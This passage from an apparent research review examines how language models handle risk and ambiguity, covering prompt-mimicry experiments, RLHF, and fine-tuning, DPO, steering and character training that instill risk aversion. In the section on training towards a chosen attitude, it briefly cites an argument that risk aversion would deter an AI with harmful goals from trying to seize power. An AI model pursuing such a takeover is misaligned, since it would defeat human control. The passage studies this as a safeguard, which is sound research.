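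Researchers could instead apply the structural rewordings to the version in which the known urn holds 49 red, 49 black and 2 white balls. Under every wording, a model that only breaks ties would switch to the other urn, while an ambiguity-averse model would keep choosing the known one. If the choice depended on the wording, neither description would fit the model.

Rewording an ambiguous bet would need more care than rewording a gamble with stated odds. If a prompt changes "an unknown mixture" to "a random mixture", it could reasonably be read to mean that every mixture is equally likely, which turns the ambiguous bet into a risky one with an even chance. If the prompt adds that the experimenter filled the urn, it gives a reason to suspect a trick. A change in the model's choice after either edit could be a sensible response to new information.

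## Experiments that plant or train an attitude to uncertainty

Researchers can investigate where a model's attitude to uncertainty might come from by trying to create one. They can describe human choices in the prompt and see whether the model copies them, or train the model further towards a chosen attitude. So far they have done this only with attitudes to risk.

### Copying reported choices

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. They said that the two are worth the same, but that people prefer, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas and 407 Tenits to 413 Tanas. They swapped the names in half the runs. The model then chose between a sure amount of one currency and a lottery with an even chance of 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. The lottery always pays the equivalent of 10, so a sure 10 is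 worth the same as the lottery, and a sure 8 or 5 is worth less.

Both models took the sure amount more often when it was in the currency people preferred. The effect was moderate to large, with Cohen's d (a difference measured in standard deviations) given as 0.61 in one passage and 0.82 in another. When the sure amount was 10, 37.5 percent of runs copied people's preference, taking the sure amount in the preferred currency but not in the other. Only 17 percent did so when it was 5, which meant giving up half the payoff. The reported choices imply a premium of between 1.5 and 9 percent for the preferred currency, which could justify taking a sure 10 but not a sure 8 or 5.

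In a second experiment, the reports revealed no preference between the currencies. People chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas and 413 Tenits over 407 Tanas, as anyone who valued the currencies equally would. The models still favored Tenits (d = 0.72), and they again copied less as copying became more expensive. In every run, GPT-4o inferred that people preferred the currency they had chosen.

A model could make the same mistake with Ellsberg's urns by treating people's tie-breaking choices as strict preferences. It could then learn an ambiguity aversion that those choices don't establish.

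### Copying loss aversion

The other experiments concern loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. The model could accept or refuse coin tosses that paid $6 on one side and cost between $2 and $7 on the other. Yechiam and Tarabeih estimated the weight on losses, λ, by averaging two ratios: $6 divided by the smallest loss the model refused, and $6 divided by the largest loss it accepted.

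| Largest loss accepted | λ | Average value of the best bet refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $3 | 1.75 | $1.00 |
| $4 | 1.35 | $0.50 |
| $5 | 1.10 | $0 |
| $6 | 0.93 | −$0.50 |

The expected-value rule allows either of the last two rows, because a bet of $6 against $6 is a tie.

Before choosing, each model read made-up results from an experiment on people. In one version, most people refused to risk $4 or more. In the other, most accepted every bet up to and including the tie. Qwen's average λ was 1.74 after the first report and about 0.93 after the second, almost exactly what copying the majority would produce. It turned down bets worth $1 on average, so it was doing more than breaking ties. GPT-4o moved less, from about 1.07 to between 1.22 and 1.26. Whether the experiment had 10,583 participants or 43 had no detectable effect on either model's copying.

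Here, the reports changed GPT-4o's choices more when the possible loss was $5, where refusing costs 50 cents on average, than at the tie, where refusing costs nothing on average. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that the model was slightly loss averse to begin with. But a λ of 1.07 would also result if the model followed expected value and refused the tie in about five runs out of six. The loss-averse report could then add few refusals at the tie. When GPT-4o answered all the bets together, the reports affected only the tie, so copying the loss aversion no longer reduced its expected winnings.

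Finally, the researchers gave the models the abstracts of three real reviews that treat loss aversion as a bias and put people's average loss aversion (λ) at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. GPT-4o's own λ was 1.79 after the abstract with the highest figure and 1.04 after the one with the lowest. Qwen's varied much less, from 1.17 to 1.05. With the full papers instead of the abstracts, GPT-4o's λ ranged from 1.52 to 1.08.

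Describing the behavior as a bias didn't stop GPT-4o from copying it. However, the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided. A model that must base a personal choice on a paper about other people may reasonably answer as those people would, so the experiment partly measures how well models follow instructions.

### A warning that backfired

*Behavioral Economics of AI* tested a prompt without that problem. The researchers had GPT-4o summarize the 1979 paper that introduced prospect theory, which describes how people's choices under risk depart from expected utility. They added the summary to the rational-investor role and told models to avoid the mistakes it described. On three questions about risk, rational answers fell by about 29 percent and human-like answers rose by about 20 percent. A four-step guide to calculating expected utility didn't help either.

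The researchers attribute the effect to information overload. They had found something similar in a forecasting task, where more detail about how the data arose made the models' forecasts more biased. Another possible cause is that the models imitate the human answers, which the summary describes in detail. Replacing the summary with an unrelated text of the same length would help distinguish the two explanations.

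Part of the fall may also come from the scoring. On the question that pairs a sure $500 gain with a sure $500 loss, the study counts the sure option as rational both times. The summary lists caution about gains and gambling on losses as human errors. A model that avoided both would gamble on the gain and accept the sure loss, which the study would score as neither rational nor human-like. This scoring can't explain the rise in human-like answers, though.

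### Text in a prompt and text in training data

Both sets of results are consistent with models picking up attitudes from human writing. In these experiments, describing biased choices to a model could push it towards making them, even when the description came with a statement that they are mistakes. Training on textbook accounts of Ellsberg's urns might have the same effect.

But the effect of a prompt is weak evidence about the effect of training on the same text. In a prompt, the description sits right next to the question, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat it as a hint about the answer the user wants. In training, the same passage would be a tiny part of the data, which for Llama 3 exceeded 15 trillion tokens. The data would also include opposing passages that recommend expected value, and later stages of training could undo the passage's effect.

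GPT-4o's behavior without any report is a reason for doubt. Its training data presumably included many claims that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains, yet its λ was only 1.09. A model would score about the same if it accepted a bet only when accepting had a higher expected value than refusing.

A better test would train one copy of a model on documents that describe people paying for known odds, and another copy on documents that describe people ignoring ambiguity. Researchers would then give both copies the urn questions with none of those documents in the prompt.

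### The preference-training conjecture

RLHF may be another source of such attitudes. *Behavioral Economics of AI* conjectures that RLHF has helped make newer and larger models' preferences more human-like. It attributes the accompanying improvement in beliefs to more training data and computing power, which help a model identify the correct answer.

The conjecture is plausible for urns because neither urn is a wrong choice when the prizes are equal, so a judge who favors the known one has no error to notice. But the study can't test it, because all 12 models had RLHF and the study doesn't measure how much each received. The trend with size is particularly hard to attribute to RLHF, since large and small models of the same generation may have had similar preference training. That trend is also the weaker one. Larger models gave significantly fewer rational answers, but the rise in human-like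 answers was not statistically significant.

Ouyang and colleagues did make models more cautious by training them on ethical replies, but they used supervised examples instead of judgments between replies.

To test the conjecture, researchers would need to vary the human judgments used in training. They could train three copies of one supervised checkpoint. The first would learn from judges who prefer the urn with 49 red, 49 black and 2 white balls to the unknown urn, the second from judges who prefer the unknown urn, and the third from ordinary preference data. If the first two copies' attitudes to ambiguity moved in opposite directions, that would show that human judgments can shape the attitude. The third copy would show whether the judgments in ordinary preference data also shape it.

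Researchers could also give the reward model two equally long answers to this question, one for each urn, and compare the scores. Reward models can be trained to favor attitudes this specific. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained one that scored moderately risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or excessively cautious reasoning in 99.6 percent of comparisons.

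### Training models towards a chosen attitude to risk

Some researchers want to make models risk averse. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues that this would be a safeguard if an AI system turned out to have harmful goals. A risk-averse system would tend to prefer a likely, modest payment for cooperating over a small chance of seizing much more.

Wang and colleagues showed that training can give models several different attitudes to uncertainty. They used utility functions to generate choices between lotteries, then trained their six models on those choices with supervised fine-tuning or DPO. For two of the models, the table gives the percentage of new choices that matched the target.

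| Target | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, supervised | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, supervised | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DPO | Best possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate risk aversion | 83.4 | 92.2 | 86.0 | 88.6 | 94.3 |
| Risk seeking | 92.3 | 98.3 | 94.1 | 97.8 | 99.9 |
| Prospect theory | 85.2 | 92.6 | 87.1 | 88.9 | 94.7 |

DPO taught risk seeking at least as accurately as risk aversion, so the method doesn't inherently make models cautious. Its effect depends on which replies the training pairs favor.

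Putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt did not instill the intended attitudes. The attitudes instilled by training carried over unevenly to a questionnaire about five areas of life, where the models differed most on financial risks and much less on health, ethical, social and recreational ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether risk aversion learned from small bets would carry over to enormous ones. Their target was a chooser who values a change of x dollars at

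u(x) = −e<sup>−0.01x</sup>

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on low-stakes gambles to choose like a risk-averse person who values an even chance of $100 at about $38 and places almost no added value on gains beyond a few hundred dollars. They then tested it on stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, the model chose the safe option 2 percent of the time. The rate rose to about 70 percent with supervised training, 52 percent with DPO and 39 percent with activation steering. Four other models showed similar effects, but the researchers consider the results too inconsistent to provide a reliable safeguard.

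*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that steering vectors based on a model's own risk-related behavior give much better control than vectors from contrasting prompts.

### Training from a description of a character

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used a constitution, a written description of a character, in place of worked examples. The character is risk averse about its own money and computing power but still accepts clearly good bets. The constitution also includes the utility formula above, and the researchers wrote 12 versions of it.

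During training, a "student" model answers questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one. A "teacher", which is the same model with the constitution in its prompt, then assigns a probability to each token the student wrote. The training signal for a token is

r = log p<sub>student</sub> − log p<sub>teacher</sub>

Training makes a token less likely when r is positive, meaning the student gave it a higher probability than the teacher did, and more likely when r is negative. The student gradually learns to answer as the teacher would, without seeing the constitution. None of the 960 training questions was a menu of bets with stated odds, so the main test used an unfamiliar format.

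The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the target, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes. The last three columns show the same models trained with methods from Zhang and colleagues. Tie training is supervised training in which some examples have equally good options.

| Model | Original | Best constitution | Supervised | Tie training | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
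| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3 | 53.7 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7 | 39.3 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 43.3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7 | 85.6 | 65.6 | 59.3 | 11.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8 | 90.5 | 47.3 | 88.6 | 13.0 |

The comparison favors character training, because its column shows the best of 12 attempts and the others show one attempt each. Even so, no method worked well on every model. DPO more than doubled the score of Qwen3.8-27B but barely changed either Gemma model, so the effect of preference training may differ between model families.

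The same text can also have very different effects in a prompt and in training. Qwen3.8-27B matched the target in 85.8 percent of choices with its best constitution in the prompt, compared with 39.3 percent after training on it. The test's instructions to think briefly and return only a label may have lowered the trained model's score. The trained model averaged 95 percent without those instructions and with the decision in other formats.

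A high score at large stakes doesn't prove that a model has learned the formula. One test item offers these bets:

| Bet | Chance of a gain | Chance of losing $70,000 | Average value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 86% chance of $28,000 | 14% | $14,280 |
| B | 78% chance of $890,000 | 22% | $678,800 |

The target chooser takes A, because the chance of the loss outweighs everything else. A model could get this right by always choosing the bet that is more likely to win.

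Further tests suggest that Gemma-4-31B had learned something cruder than the formula. In one set of 64 questions, the target chooser would accept every gamble. The original model and the model with the constitution in its prompt both did so, but the trained version refused all 64. When the trained version could split a budget between a gamble and a safe option, it put nothing into the gamble, and its answer was usually two tokens long. The trained Qwen models, which wrote out long calculations in the budget task, accepted almost all of the 64 gambles.

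Gemma-4-31B's caution extended to computing time, where its score rose from 23 to 81 percent. The score rose only from 21 to 26 percent for a user's money and didn't change for lives saved. The constitution limits the character's caution to its own resources, so the small change for a user's money may be consistent with it.

As a side effect, training made all four models more likely to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. In Qwen3.8-27B, the share of such answers rose from 33 percent to between 68 and 78 percent, depending on the constitution. A constitution about a small-town mineral museum raised it to 53 percent, so part of the increase was unrelated to risk. The museum constitution had no such effect in Gemma-4-31B. General knowledge scores barely changed.

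### Installing an attitude to ambiguity

Dhoot and colleagues came closest to testing attitudes to ambiguity when they replaced the stated odds with words such as "likely". The best character-trained version of each model chose the target option at least 95 percent of the time. But the odds of both bets were given in words, so no model had to choose between a bet with known odds and one with vague odds. Under the constitution, the model must also convert words into numbers before calculating, as an ambiguity-neutral chooser would.

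These studies show that further training can give a model a new attitude to risk. The same methods could probably give it a new attitude to ambiguity, although nobody appears to have tried. Even if they worked, that would not show that ordinary post-training changes a model's attitude to ambiguity.

A simpler first test would use the models already trained in risk aversion to check whether that training also makes them avoid unknown odds. Risk aversion gives no reason to accept a lower chance of the same prize. If a model has learned only the utility formula, it should choose the unknown urn over the known urn with 49 red, 49 black and 2 white balls. Gemma-4-31B's indiscriminate refusals suggest that it might choose the known urn instead.

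A constitution could instill ambiguity aversion alone by telling the model to value every dollar equally but put a weight of 0.75 on the worst case when the odds are unknown. The earlier tests that make the known urn steadily worse could then show whether the model had learned this rule or only to avoid anything unknown.
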